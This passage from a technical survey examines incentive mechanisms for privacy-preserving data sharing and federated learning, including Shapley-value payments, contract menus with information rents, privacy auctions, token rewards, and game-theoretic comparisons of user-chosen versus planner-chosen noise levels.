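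Kang and colleagues point out that the single user in the average is an artefact of the model, which still counts a lower privacy cost for that user even though an average of one reveals as much to the server as direct sharing. In effect, nine of the ten users gave up their data in full.

The server thus lets users keep their privacy when it can do without their information, and pays them to give up privacy when each person's data is distinctive. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a private option will attract unusual users, because the server gains most from moving those users to a less private one. But the middle privacy level here hides who sent what, which is the information a targeted advertiser wants. A server training one shared model would lose less from averaging.

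### How realistic the assumptions are

Kang and colleagues argue that a server can plausibly know the privacy costs of the businesses it deals with. A health company could study each hospital and insurer it works with, and a platform might learn its partners' costs over time. The assumption of known costs is harder to defend for phone owners, whose choices in the experiments described earlier depended heavily on how the options were presented.

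A server that misjudges users' privacy cost c can lose a lot, and it loses more by guessing too low. Suppose it believes that c is 0.3 in the two-user example and sets α = 0.6. If c is really 0.2, the server keeps 0.40 but could have kept 0.60. If c is 0.35, each user contributes only half the time and the server keeps 0.23. If c is 0.4, users have no reason to contribute and the server gets nothing, but it would have kept 0.21 with α = 0.75. If the server asks users for their costs, they gain by exaggerating.

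The value of the data is also harder to determine than it appears in the formulas. Kang and colleagues accept that it may depend on a product's revenue or a large network's performance, and that the platform may sometimes simply choose it. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tested how much such decisions matter. The Shapley value requires a value for every group of records, including groups too small to train a sensible model. An analyst might treat groups below some cutoff size as worthless, but there is no agreed cutoff. On a set of credit records, varying it between zero and a tenth of the data could change the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times the average.

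The final model was the same in every case, so nobody could tell from it which cutoff was right. Diehl and Wilson also showed that someone wanting to favour a particular group could find the most favourable definition with little extra effort. A server that both sets α and defines the value could therefore satisfy every fairness condition and still direct more money to a group it favours.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because each additional user doubles the number of possible groups. Ten users can form 1,024 groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. Kang and colleagues kept their simulation manageable by treating users with equal amounts of data as interchangeable. They expect that approximations developed for large models would work in practice.

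Payments can leak information too. In Kang and colleagues' examples, payments depend only on how much data each user has and how they share it, because value is measured as expected accuracy. If the server measured how much each user's actual data improved a model, the payments would depend on the data itself. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) explains that noise is a poor remedy because one record takes part in many of the comparisons behind the Shapley values. The record's possible influence grows with the number of comparisons, even if the server limits its effect on each one, so hiding that influence would take a great deal of noise.

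Another assumption is that the server can divide the value and pay it out. Shapley's original paper, republished as *A value for n-person games* (2009), lists transferable value among the theory's assumptions. Money fits this assumption, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people often get discounts or access to a service instead. In federated learning, the reward may be the model itself, which the server can give to one user without taking it from another.

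*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Shapley value to this case. Each organisation chooses its own ε, adds noise to a statistical summary of its data, and sends the summary to a mediator. The mediator measures how far the noisy summaries shift its beliefs about the model and uses this to compute Shapley values. The organisation with the highest Shapley value gets the best model. The others get less informative versions, which the mediator produces by reducing the data's influence on them.

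An adjustable exponent sets how unequal the rewards are. Sim and colleagues set it to 0.2 in their experiments, so an organisation with a tenth of the highest Shapley value would receive a model worth 10^(−0.2), or 63%, of the best one. With an exponent of 1, it would receive a model worth 10%. They tested the scheme with three organisations on synthetic data, California house prices and diabetes records, using a variant of differential privacy that protects single records. They varied one organisation's ε from 0.004 to 12.5 and kept the other two at 0.2. As that organisation accepted weaker privacy, its reward rose.

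Giving weaker models to organisations that choose stricter privacy is meant to discourage them from choosing more privacy than they need. But it withholds a better model that could be shared with no extra resources, which leaves the strict user worse off without giving anything to anyone else. Sim and colleagues guarantee that joining is better than training alone on one's own noisy summary, but not that it is better than training alone on one's exact data, as a hospital would normally do. The scheme also needs models that a fixed summary can describe. In ordinary federated learning, every participant receives the latest model in each round, so the server has no weaker version to hand out.

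A user who values the shared model needs less money to contribute. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) includes this benefit by adding the model's accuracy on the user's own task to the payment and subtracting the cost of contributing. Kang and colleagues leave it out. Suppose that each of their two users also gets a benefit equal to a fifth of the total value, whether or not they contribute. When one user already contributes, the other's contribution raises the total value by 1/3, and so raises this benefit by about 0.07. At c = 0.3, the server could then get both users to contribute with α = 0.47 instead of 0.6.

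Finally, the users have to find the equilibrium, which in the two-user example requires knowing α, the value of each combination of data, and the other user's cost. Kang and colleagues call such knowledge a standard assumption in game theory and conclude that the platform must publish its incentives in full. Even full publication may not be enough, because Procaccia and colleagues proved that when a user's benefit depends on who contributes the data, there may be no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice, and the best equilibrium can have a far higher cost than cooperation.

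Kang and colleagues allow random choices, arguing that users deal with a platform repeatedly and care about their long-run average. This suits data that changes, such as a person's location, since someone who shares it half the time keeps it private the other half. But it works poorly for fixed facts such as a diagnosis, because a user who sends one without noise reveals it the first time and cannot undo that by sending nothing in the next round.

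## Setting rewards when privacy costs are hidden

To pay each user exactly their privacy cost, a server has to know that cost. If it asks, a user with c = 1 gains by claiming that c = 3, and the server can't check. It can still set the rewards so that each user does best by choosing the option meant for users with their privacy cost. The server then has to pay more than the users' privacy costs, and the extra expense can lead it to leave out the most sensitive users, even without the rule of equal pay for equal data that excluded them when costs were known.

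### Pricing a menu

Suppose 80 users have c = 1 and 20 have c = 3. The server knows these numbers but not each user's c. It offers a weak option with ε = 4, meant for the 80, and a strict option with ε = 1, meant for the 20. Joining has no fixed cost, and a user who is indifferent between two options takes the one meant for them.

The reward for the strict option must be 3, because a user with c = 3 has a privacy cost of 3 at ε = 1. The reward for the weak option must be 6, even though its users have a privacy cost of only 4. A user with c = 1 could instead take the strict option, receive 3 and keep a surplus of 2 after a privacy cost of 1, so the weak option must leave them at least as much.

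| User | Surplus from weak option (pays 6) | Surplus from strict option (pays 3) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c = 3 | −6 | 0 |

Economists call a menu incentive compatible if each type of user prefers the option meant for them. The surplus of 2 is an information rent, which the server pays only because it can't observe which users have c = 1.

| Server's offer | Total payment |
|---|---|
| Both options, costs known | 380 |
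| Both options, costs hidden | 540 |
| Weak option only | 320 |

When users' privacy costs are hidden, dropping the strict option saves the server 220, or 11 for each of the 20 noisy updates that option would have brought in. Only 3 of that 11 would go to the user who supplies the update. The other 8 is the update's share of the rents paid to the 80 less sensitive users. If a noisy update is worth 5 to the server, a server that knew every user's cost would buy it for 3. A server that didn't would have to pay 11 in total, so it would choose to exclude users who would have accepted 3.

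The noisy updates may be worth much less than 5. Suppose each update reports a single value between 0 and 1 with local Laplace noise, and the values have a variance of 0.25 across users. The total variance of a report is then 0.375 at ε = 4 and 2.25 at ε = 1, so one weak report gives the server as much information about the average as six strict ones. The 20 strict reports are worth about 3.3 extra weak ones, which would cost about 13 in total at 4 each.

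That comparison assumes that both groups have similar data. If their averages differ by 0.5, leaving out the 20 sensitive users shifts the estimate by 0.1, which is more than the typical random error of 0.07 from 80 weak reports. A server that measures only noise and payments would not detect this shift.

Sensitive users are most expensive to include when they are a small minority. If the proportions were reversed, with 20 users at c = 1 and 80 at c = 3, each strict update would add only 3.5 to the total, because the server would pay rent to fewer people and spread it over more updates.

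The server can also reduce the rent by making the strict option less attractive to the other users. If it lowered that option's ε from 1 to 0.5, it would pay 1.5 for the strict option and 5 for the weak one, or 430 in total. This halves the extra cost from 220 to 110, but with local noise the 20 reports would contain only about a quarter as much information as before, so the cheaper strict option can be even worse value.

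Pricing a menu also requires a good estimate of how sensitive users are. If the 20 users have c = 3.5, they will decline the strict option at a reward of 3. The server will still pay the other 80 users 6 each, so it will spend 160 on rent without getting the updates that the rent was meant to secure.

### Choosing an option or reporting a number

Instead of showing a menu, the server could ask each user for c and assign the option that a user with that c would have chosen. In the example, a user who reports 1 gets ε = 4 and a payment of 6, and a user who reports 3 gets ε = 1 and a payment of 3. No user gains by lying, because a false report would get them an option they would not have chosen from the menu. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in its setting, a server loses nothing by considering only schemes in which users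 report their sensitivity truthfully.

The two approaches are equivalent in theory, but users who report c have to give a number and trust that exaggerating won't help them. They also reveal more than users who choose between two options, because that choice shows only a range for c.

When users report their privacy sensitivity, the server can adjust each person's terms based on what the others reported. It can then find the right reward from the reports, without knowing beforehand how sensitivity is distributed among users.

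### Buying the same ε from nearly everyone

*Selling Privacy at Auction* describes an auction that works this way. A hospital already holds a yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain illness, and an analyst wants to know how many have it. Because the hospital already has this fact, people can lie only about c.

Ghosh and Roth proved the minimum privacy an analyst has to buy. To get within αn/4 of the true count at least two thirds of the time, the analyst needs an ε of at least 1/(αn) from at least (1 − α)n people. Otherwise, more than αn people would each have almost no influence on the result. At least half of them would give the same answer, so changing αn/2 of those answers would move the true count by αn/2 but barely affect the published count. Drawing a small random sample doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might be drawn loses some privacy.

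The analyst therefore needs a small ε from nearly everyone. If the budget is B, the auction works as follows:

1. Sort people by their reported c, from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th person's cost at ε = 1/(n − k) is no more than B/k.
3. Buy that ε from the first k people, and nothing from the rest.
4. Pay all k people the same price, which is either B/k or what the same ε would cost the first person left out, whichever is lower.

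The published count includes half of the people left out, as a guess, and Laplace noise matched to ε.

For example, suppose 1,000 people have sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the budget is about 480. The analyst buys ε = 0.05 from 980 of them for 0.49 each. The noise has a standard deviation of 28, and the 20 missing people can add an error of at most 10. The 980 sellers' privacy costs total about 240, so half the budget is information rent. With a budget of 240, the analyst would buy ε = 0.026 from 961 people, and the noise would be about twice as large.

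Ghosh and Roth proved that reporting their true privacy cost is each seller's best strategy whatever the others do, because the report decides whether they sell but not the price they get. They also proved that no other truthful auction that buys one level of ε at one price can get a more accurate count from the same budget. When the analyst has a fixed accuracy target instead of a fixed budget, the best auction of this type pays every seller the lowest cost reported by anyone left out.

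These theorems hold for any distribution of c, but they treat only the illness as private, not the reported c. This is reasonable if c is unrelated to the illness. Ghosh and Roth proved that no such auction can give a useful answer if the reports must also be protected and c has no upper limit.

### A different ε for each sensitivity

Ghosh and Roth's auction gives all sellers the same ε, whereas Fallah and colleagues vary ε continuously with each user's reported privacy sensitivity. Each user holds one number, equal to an unknown average plus random variation, and the server wants to estimate the average. Users can't falsify their numbers. They also want an accurate estimate, for example to guide a medical treatment, but they see it only if they join. The server knows how privacy sensitivity is distributed, and it minimises the sum of its squared error and its payments.

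Suppose the server gives a level ε(c) to a user who reports c, averaged over what the other users might report. Fallah and colleagues prove that honesty is then in users' interest only if ε(c) never rises with c and the expected payment, at its lowest, is

t(c) = c·ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz − (V − E),

where the integral runs over all sensitivities z above c, V is the squared error if the user relies on their own number, and E is the expected squared error of the shared estimate. The first term covers the user's privacy cost. The integral is the information rent, which depends on how much ε the server buys from people more sensitive than this user. The last term is a discount, because a user who benefits from the estimate accepts less money.

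The formula gives the right rent in the two-option example, where users don't benefit from accuracy. A user with c between 1 and 3 would take the strict option with ε = 1, and a user with c above 3 would stay out. The integral for a user with c = 1 is therefore 2, and the payment is 4 + 2 = 6.

Buying privacy from one user raises the rents of all less sensitive users, so the server has to count more than that user's own cost. It uses the virtual cost,

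ψ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a user's sensitivity is below c and f(c) is the probability density at c. If sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the virtual cost is 2c, twice the real one. The figure of 11 for each noisy update in the earlier example is the equivalent for two types: the user's own cost of 3, plus a rent of 2 for each of 80 people divided among 20.

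After receiving the reports, the server chooses the values of ε that minimise

(n + 1)·E + Σ ψ(cᵢ)·εᵢ.

The error counts once for the server and once for each of the n users, because every user accepts a lower payment when the estimate is more accurate. The server therefore pays users to give up more privacy when they care about the estimate's accuracy than when they care only about money.

Fallah and colleagues illustrate this with two users whose sensitivities are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 and whose numbers have a variance of 0.25. If the first user has c = 1 and the server adds central noise, the paper's equations give the following values.

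| Second user's c | First user's ε | Second user's ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1.1 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.45 |
| 1.3 | 2.16 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 or more | 2.29 | 0 |

As the second user reports a higher sensitivity, their protection improves smoothly, but their influence quickly falls to zero. At c = 1.2, they get a quarter of the first user's ε, and their number counts a quarter as much in the estimate. From about c = 1.33, the server doesn't use their data. With more users, the server still excludes anyone whose virtual cost is above a cutoff, which depends on everyone's reports.

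Whether noise is added centrally or locally also affects who is left out. Fallah and colleagues prove that the server does at least as well with central noise as with local noise. They also describe large groups in which a user slightly more privacy-sensitive than the others still contributes under central noise but not under local noise. With central noise, removing that user gives everyone else's data more weight, which raises their ε and the payments they require, so the server has a reason to keep the user. Removing the user has no such effect with local noise, because each person's ε depends only on the noise they add themselves.

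If users could see the estimate without joining, as when a company gives its finished model to everyone, the server would have to pay more, but the best values of ε would stay the same. The result depends on sensitivity being unrelated to the data. Fallah and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the sample may be biased and need correction. Their theorems cover estimating a single number, not training a model.

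### Sharing a fixed reward among users

*Trading Data For Learning* (Hu and Gong, 2020) proposes a simpler scheme for federated learning, in which users don't report c, their cost per unit of privacy loss. The server announces a total reward R, and each user chooses a privacy loss ρ. The server sets the noise to match each user's ρ and divides R among users in proportion to it. ρ comes from a variant of differential privacy in which losses add up over rounds.

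A user's share of the total reward R depends on how much privacy the others give up. Hu and Gong derive a unique equilibrium for each R, in which a user takes part only if their privacy sensitivity c is less than the sum of all participants' sensitivities divided by one less than the number of participants.

If 80 users have c = 1 and 20 have c = 3, this limit is 80/79, or about 1.01, so the 20 stay out. A total reward of 324 leads each of the other 80 to choose ρ = 4, which costs them 4 and earns them 4.05. Competition for the shared reward removes almost all of the information rent. But the limit doesn't depend on R, so a larger reward would lead the same 80 users to give up more privacy without ever bringing in the other 20.

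The rule is even more restrictive when sensitivities vary continuously. Hu and Gong simulated up to 1,000 users with sensitivities between 1 and 5. If these are evenly spaced, only about 23 of the 1,000 take part. The number rises to about 46 for a range of 1 to 2 and falls to 16 for a range of 1 to 10. This scheme would work badly for a server that wants data from a broad population, however efficiently it pays those who join.

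The equilibrium is a mathematical result that assumes the users' sensitivities are known. Hu and Gong write that users must report their sensitivities so the server can choose R, but don't prove that users would report them honestly. Their simulations use assumed privacy costs and calculate the model's accuracy from a formula instead of training a model.

### Contracts with several kinds of cost

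A server that offers a contract menu pays the information rent openly. *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) proposes a menu in which each item specifies how much data a user must train on and what they will be paid. Everyone has the same ε. Users differ in their computing, communication and privacy costs, and the server knows only how common each combination of costs is.

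Wu and colleagues add these costs into one cost per unit of data, then rank the types of user by it. With eight types, the server would have to check that each type is willing to join and doesn't prefer any of the seven items meant for the others, which makes 64 conditions. They show that the server only needs to make the most expensive type just willing to join and to compare neighbouring types. It pays the most expensive type exactly its cost, then works down the ranking, paying each type the reward of the type just above it plus its own cost of supplying the extra data.

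The same method sets the payment for each privacy option if ε replaces the amount of data. The strict option (ε = 1) pays 3. Moving to the weak option (ε = 4) costs a user with c = 1 another 3, so the weak option pays 6.

This reward rule comes from a theorem, but the comparisons with other schemes come from simulations on handwritten digits, with a fitted accuracy curve and assumed costs for each type of user. When the server knew everyone's costs, it paid users just enough to cover them and kept the whole surplus. When costs were hidden, users earned a rent above their costs and the server earned somewhat less. This rent grew with the number of user types, because it was harder for the server to tell users apart.

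Wu and colleagues require the contract to be acceptable to every type, and their formula for the model's performance requires some data from each. Because this rules out exclusion, sensitive users train on less data instead of dropping out. Without these requirements, a server might drop a type, as in the two-option example.

The differential privacy guarantees in both Wu and colleagues' and Hu and Gong's schemes also protect single records, not everything a user holds.

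### Tokens that buy access to the model

Hospitals and companies often care more about the trained model than about money. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) describes a scheme that gives participants tokens they can spend only on the latest model. A participant adds local noise to each update and earns more tokens for a larger ε.

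The server picks a target ε and sets the rates so that a participant at the target earns just enough tokens to buy the next model. Tokens expire, and participants may not keep training from an old model. Anyone who chooses a smaller ε soon has too few tokens for the next model and has to leave, while choosing a larger ε means giving up more privacy without gaining anything. Pagoti and colleagues prove that every participant therefore chooses exactly the target.

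The server can run this scheme without knowing anyone's privacy costs, but users no longer have a real choice. Although the scheme sets token rates for different privacy levels, only one level allows a user to stay. In the earlier token scheme that Pagoti and colleagues used for comparison, users who chose strict privacy still received the model, but less often.

Users remain as long as each new version improves the model by more than their privacy loss in that round. Improvements shrink as training goes on, so if the target ε is too high, everyone leaves before training ends. Simulations with three participants tested this on handwritten digits, using assumed functions for the model's value and the privacy loss. All three left after round 10 at ε = 25 and at round 42 at ε = 17, but they stayed for all 50 rounds at ε = 15. Splitting ten participants into two groups that took turns also helped,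 because each participant then got two rounds of improvement for one round of privacy loss. At ε = 20, training with the groups lasted until the end, while training without them collapsed at round 28.

These are very weak guarantees, since 50 rounds at ε = 15 could add up to 750.

The proof also assumes that participants report their ε honestly. Pagoti and colleagues argue that participants have no reason to lie, since no money is involved and extra noise would harm the model they want. But tokens buy something valuable, and one participant's noise may make little difference to the model. The proof itself assumes that the model's value doesn't change when a single participant adds less noise. A participant who secretly adds more noise than they report could then get nearly the same model while giving up less privacy.

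### Auctions designed by a neural network

*Privacy as Commodity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two auctions for federated learning. The simpler one selects and pays users by the same rule as Ghosh and Roth's auction, and the paper shows that users do best by reporting honestly.

However, Ghosh and Roth chose ε = 1/(n − k) for a count with noise added centrally, while Sun and colleagues add noise locally to each user's update. If 980 of 1,000 users sold, the formula would give ε = 0.05, and each update would be almost pure noise. The proof that users will be honest still holds, but Ghosh and Roth's proof of accuracy doesn't apply.

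Their main proposal, MFG-RegretNet, uses neural networks to set each user's privacy level and payment. The networks receive everyone's bids and the average bid. During training, the system calculates each user's regret, the most they could have gained by bidding dishonestly, and adjusts the networks to reduce it. Unlike in Fallah and colleagues' scheme, the server doesn't need a formula for how sensitivity is distributed.

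The payment is a learned fraction of the user's own bid, so a higher bid could bring a higher payment. Only the training to reduce regret discourages overbidding, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the neural version is only approximately truthful. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, by contrast, a seller's bid can't raise their own payment.

Sun and colleagues make the problem manageable for large groups by having each user respond to the average bid rather than to every other user. They prove that when users do this, nobody can gain more by deviating than a constant divided by roughly the square root of the number of users. The theorem covers the exact solution of this simplified game, which the neural networks only approximate.

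Sun and colleagues report that, in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, MFG-RegretNet beat existing schemes on truthfulness, revenue and users' total surplus, with competitive model accuracy. They generated the users' privacy valuations from assumed formulas and distributions, so the results don't show how real people would bid.

### Choosing whom to pay and how often

In federated learning, the server also decides how often each user takes part. *JSAM* sets this frequency together with ε and the payment. Users report their privacy sensitivity, and the server minimises its payments plus an upper bound on the training error. The bound has one term for noise and another for how unevenly the server selects users.

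The provably best selection rule ranks users by virtual cost and never selects those above a cutoff. It selects most of the others equally often, at the same rate as if nobody were excluded. Almost all of the excluded users' chance of selection goes to the user with the lowest virtual cost. For example, if the server excludes 10 of 100 users, that user's chance in each draw can rise from 1% to 11%.

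A second theorem gives the best ε for each user, which grows with how often the server selects them and falls as their virtual cost rises. If two users are selected equally often and one has eight times the other's virtual cost, that user gets half the ε. The least sensitive user can still be the most expensive overall, because frequent participation requires a larger total ε. Including rents, a user selected 11% of the time would cost the server about 1.7 times as much as a user who has five times the virtual cost but is selected 1% of the time.

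The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, with 100 simulated users and 10 selected per round for 1,000 rounds. Users' sensitivities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scheme's test accuracy was up to 15% higher than that of schemes that select everyone equally often and therefore have to compensate even the most sensitive users.

That gain is for users whose sensitivity was unrelated to their data. The error bound wouldn't reflect a link between the two, because it measures how unequal the selection is but not whose data is missing. Leaving out ten users with a rare illness counts the same as leaving out ten typical users.

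## Deciding whether users or the server should set the noise

The payment schemes reward users who accept a larger ε, but hospitals that simply pool their data get no such reward. Every hospital receives the same result, however much noise it added, so each has a reason to add more than the group would want. Pagoti and colleagues write that a participant would most like to protect their own data while everyone else gives up privacy and the model is still accurate, but training fails if all participants try this.

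Bassily and colleagues, in the May 2026 version of their paper, compare three ways of dividing the decisions:

- users choose whether to join and how much noise to add;
- users choose only whether to join, and everyone who joins gets the same ε;
- a planner picks the members and each member's ε so as to minimise the total burden on all users.

As in the small pools described earlier, a user's burden is the variance of their estimate plus a penalty for their lost privacy. Users add the noise locally even when someone else decides how much.

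### Why users add too much noise

Suppose k members with the same privacy sensitivity c share the average of their noisy values. One member's Laplace noise adds 2/(k²ε²) to the variance of that average. A member who picks their own ε therefore minimises

2/(k²ε²) + cε.

The derivative is c − 4/(k²ε³), which is zero at ε = (4/(ck²))^(1/3).

The planner counts the same noise k times, because it affects the estimate that all k members use. For each member, the planner minimises

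2/(kε²) + cε,

which gives ε = (4/(ck))^(1/3). This is larger than the user's own choice by a factor of k^(1/3), or ten in a group of a thousand.

The noise from all k members adds 2/(kε²) to the variance of the average. This equals (c²/2)^(1/3) · k^(1/3) when users choose ε, which increases as the group grows, and (c²/2)^(1/3) · k^(−1/3) when the planner chooses it, which decreases. The table applies these formulas to the users from the earlier example, who have c = 0.02 and a burden of 0.25 if they stay out.

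| Members | ε, users choose | Variance | Burden | ε, planner chooses | Variance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.151 | 0.176 | 2.71 | 0.052 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.274 | 0.279 | 1.26 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.585 | 0.586 | 0.58 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

In the group of ten, suppose everyone starts at the planner's 2.71 and one member switches to 1.26. The switch lowers that member's privacy cost by 0.029 and makes the average worse by 0.010, which leaves that member better off. The worse average also affects the other nine, adding 0.089 to their combined burden. If all ten switch, each member's burden rises from 0.106 to 0.176.

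Bassily and colleagues illustrate the same effect with three users who have c = 1 and values with a variance of 1. The users choose ε = 0.76, while the planner would choose 1.10. With the users' choice, the variance of the estimate is 1.48 and the total burden is 6.72. With the planner's choice, the variance is 0.88 (the paper rounds this to 0.89) and the total burden is 5.95. Both totals are higher than 3, the total if nobody shares anything, so these users would never form a group and the planner wouldn't want them to. The example isolates the choice of noise in a given group.

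Excess noise also limits how large a group can become. With c = 0.02, members who choose their own ε are best off in a group of about ten. Outsiders still gain by joining, but each newcomer leads the others to add more noise. With 68 members, each member's burden is 0.249, just below the 0.25 of staying out, and a 69th member would push it above that. Bassily and colleagues prove that with identical users, no group smaller than the whole population is stable if outsiders can join freely. A group of 68 could therefore last only if its members could turn away the next applicant.

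### When privacy cost depends on the size of the group

So far, a member's privacy cost has depended only on their own ε. Bassily and colleagues also let it vary with the group's size k, writing it as c · k^a · ε, with a between −1 and 1. When a = 0, group size has no effect, as with ordinary local noise. When a is negative, a larger group makes each member safer. A positive value suits groups where each additional member might leak or exploit the data, as bidders in an auction might.

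The table shows how the variance from noise changes with the number of members k.

| Exponent a | Users choose ε | Planner chooses ε |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | falls as k^(−1/3) | falls as 1/k |
| −1/2 | stays constant | falls as k^(−2/3) |
| 0 | grows as k^(1/3) | falls as k^(−1/3) |
| 1/2 | grows as k^(2/3) | stays constant |
| 1 | grows as k | grows as k^(1/3) |

For a given group of k members, the users always choose k^(2/3) times as much noise variance as the planner would, or 100 times as much with 1,000 members. When users set their own noise, a very large group keeps getting more accurate as it grows only if a is below −1/2, while the planner can achieve this for any a below 1/2. If a is above 1/2, even the planner would form only a small group or none.

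Federated learning with secure aggregation has a negative a, because nobody sees an individual update. Bassily and colleagues associate it with a = −1, where each member's privacy loss is inversely proportional to the size of the group. That seems optimistic when members add their noise independently. The sum of k equal noise terms then has a standard deviation √k times that of a single term, so with Gaussian noise each member's ε falls by a factor of √k, which corresponds to a = −1/2. At that value and c = 0.02, the noise adds 0.058 to the variance whatever the group's size. This is still much less than the 0.25 from staying out, but recruiting more members hardly helps.

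Who belongs to a stable group can also depend partly on chance. In an example with a = 1, Bassily and colleagues give three of six users low sensitivities of around 0.002 and the other three sensitivities of 0.015, 0.0155 and 0.017. The first three can form a stable group with either the user at 0.015 or the user at 0.0155, but not with both. A stable group can therefore include someone more sensitive than a person it leaves out, and finding all the stable groups may require checking every combination of users.

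### One ε with free participation

Most of the loss comes from letting users choose the noise rather than from letting them stay out. Bassily and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same centrally chosen ε and users freely decide whether to join, the best stable group comes within a constant factor of the planner's result in both accuracy and total burden. This holds for every value of a once the population is large enough.

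The constant can be large if users' sensitivities differ greatly. When a is below 1/2, the total burden is at most (c_max/c_min)^(2/3) times the planner's, where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest sensitivities. This limit is a factor of 4 if the most sensitive user is eight times as sensitive as the least sensitive, but it rises to 100, which guarantees very little, if the ratio is 1,000.

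The common ε also has to allow for people leaving. Lowering it slightly can keep the most sensitive user in the group while adding very little to the others' burden. In another of their examples, four users have c = 0.1, a fifth has c = 0.4, and staying out carries a burden of 1. If all five had to take part, the best common level would be ε = 1.71, with a total burden of 3.05. At that level the fifth user's burden is 1.02, so they leave. Lowering ε to 1.6 brings their burden just under 1, so they stay, and the total rises only to 3.06.

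A server optimising only for accuracy would make such a concession only if it needed that user. In the group of 1,000 with c = 0.02, the members' burden is lowest at ε = 0.58, but they would stay at any ε below about 12.5. At 12.5, the variance would fall from 0.006 to under 0.0003, and nearly all the benefit of joining would go to the server. Voluntary participation therefore protects users only weakly against a server that sets the noise in its own interest. The case for central control depends on whoever sets ε acting for the members, as a body elected by a group of hospitals might.

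The theorems also assume that everyone's data is equally useful, and that c has a known upper limit and is unrelated to the data. Under these assumptions, the planner's best group of any given size consists of the least sensitive users. If sensitive users also have different data, that group will be unrepresentative. In the model, users who know each other's sensitivities estimate a single number. Bassily and colleagues leave repeated averaging, as in federated training, to future work.

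### What this implies for a menu

A menu limits how much noise users can choose, but it still leaves them a choice. Suppose the members all have c = 0.02, can pick ε = 1 or ε = 4, and receive the same average either way. Moving from ε = 4 to ε = 1 saves a member 3c in privacy cost and adds 1.875/k² to the variance, so members prefer ε = 1 when c is above 0.625/k². In a group of six or more, everyone picks ε = 1.

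| Burden per member | 10 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose any ε | 0.176 | 0.586 |
| Menu of ε = 1 and ε = 4 | 0.245 | 0.022 |
| ε = 4 for everyone | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| Planner's ε | 0.106 | 0.018 |

Adding the strict option to an offer of ε = 4 removes almost all the benefit of joining for ten people, but for a thousand, the same menu is nearly as good as the planner's choice and far better than either ε = 4 for everyone or a free choice. The strict option limits the noise variance to 2/k here, which becomes negligible in a large group, whereas users with a free choice would keep lowering ε as the group grew. The large group would also attract users with c = 0.07, who would refuse ε = 4.

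This suggests that the strict option should be close to the best single ε for the expected number of members. A weak option will attract people only if it offers a larger reward, such as money or a better version of the model. The calculation uses the same simple average as Bassily and colleagues, which counts a very noisy value as much as a precise one. Giving noisy values less weight would reduce how much a strict choice harms others.

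*A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) is the closest theoretical treatment of such a restriction. In its model, users either stay out or choose any precision above a minimum set by the analyst, where precision is one divided by the variance of what a user reports. Without a minimum, each user reports less precisely as the group grows, although the overall estimate still improves. A suitable minimum raises everyone's precision without driving anybody away.

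Setting a minimum precision improves the estimate modestly. If the privacy harm to users grows with the square of precision and the group is large, the best minimum is 26% above the precision users would choose themselves, and it reduces the variance of the estimate by 21%. Chessa and colleagues found maximum improvements of about 20 to 40% in their simulations. The minimum improves accuracy by a constant factor but doesn't change how quickly accuracy improves with more users. If the analyst sets the minimum above the best value, there is no longer an equilibrium in which everyone contributes.

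A single ε achieves much more in Bassily and colleagues' model than in Chessa and colleagues', largely because people who leave lose access to the estimate. In Chessa and colleagues' model, people who leave can still use the estimate, so they lose only the small improvement their own data would have made. A hospital consortium that shares its model only with members resembles the first case. A company that gives its finished keyboard model to every phone resembles the second, and it can't demand much more than people would give voluntarily.

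The two models also treat privacy costs differently. Chessa and colleagues assume that the first small increase in precision adds almost no privacy cost and that each further increase adds more. With Laplace noise at a small ε, precision is roughly ε²/2, so a cost proportional to ε instead rises steeply with precision at first and then more slowly. This difference helps explain why the noise users choose overwhelms large groups in one model but not in the other.

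*Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) studies users who choose their privacy level from a short list. Each user weighs their training loss against privacy and, as in the neural auction described earlier, responds only to the average choice in a very large population, which makes the model a mean-field game. Zhao and Chen prove that an equilibrium exists for any finite list, but they don't compare it with what a planner would choose.

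Their results are hard to apply to a real menu. In their method, ε is the strength of the noise, so a larger ε means more noise, whereas it usually means less. The paper is also inconsistent about how users respond. In the text and a plot, ε falls as users care more about privacy, but in the appendix formula it rises, as one would expect if ε measures noise.

The experiments used five strengths between 0.1 and 2, and most users picked 0.3 or 0.5. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 9.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The δ was 1.0, so the model had no formal privacy guarantee. Zhao and Chen explain that the noise drowned out the gradients and that the condition for their privacy theorem was far from satisfied.

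None of these papers settles whether a few fixed options work better than a single ε. Bassily and colleagues compare a completely free choice with a single ε, Chessa and colleagues study a free choice above a minimum, and Zhao and Chen offer a list of options but don't compare it with a single ε.

### Noise levels that leave every user better off

A server could also set the noise so that joining is worthwhile for each participant. *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains* (Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is possible for organisations that want to estimate the same quantity. The server assigns each organisation an amount of Gaussian noise, which can differ between organisations, and each receives the others' noisy averages. Each organisation combines these with its own exact data, so the noise added to its average doesn't harm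 its own estimate.

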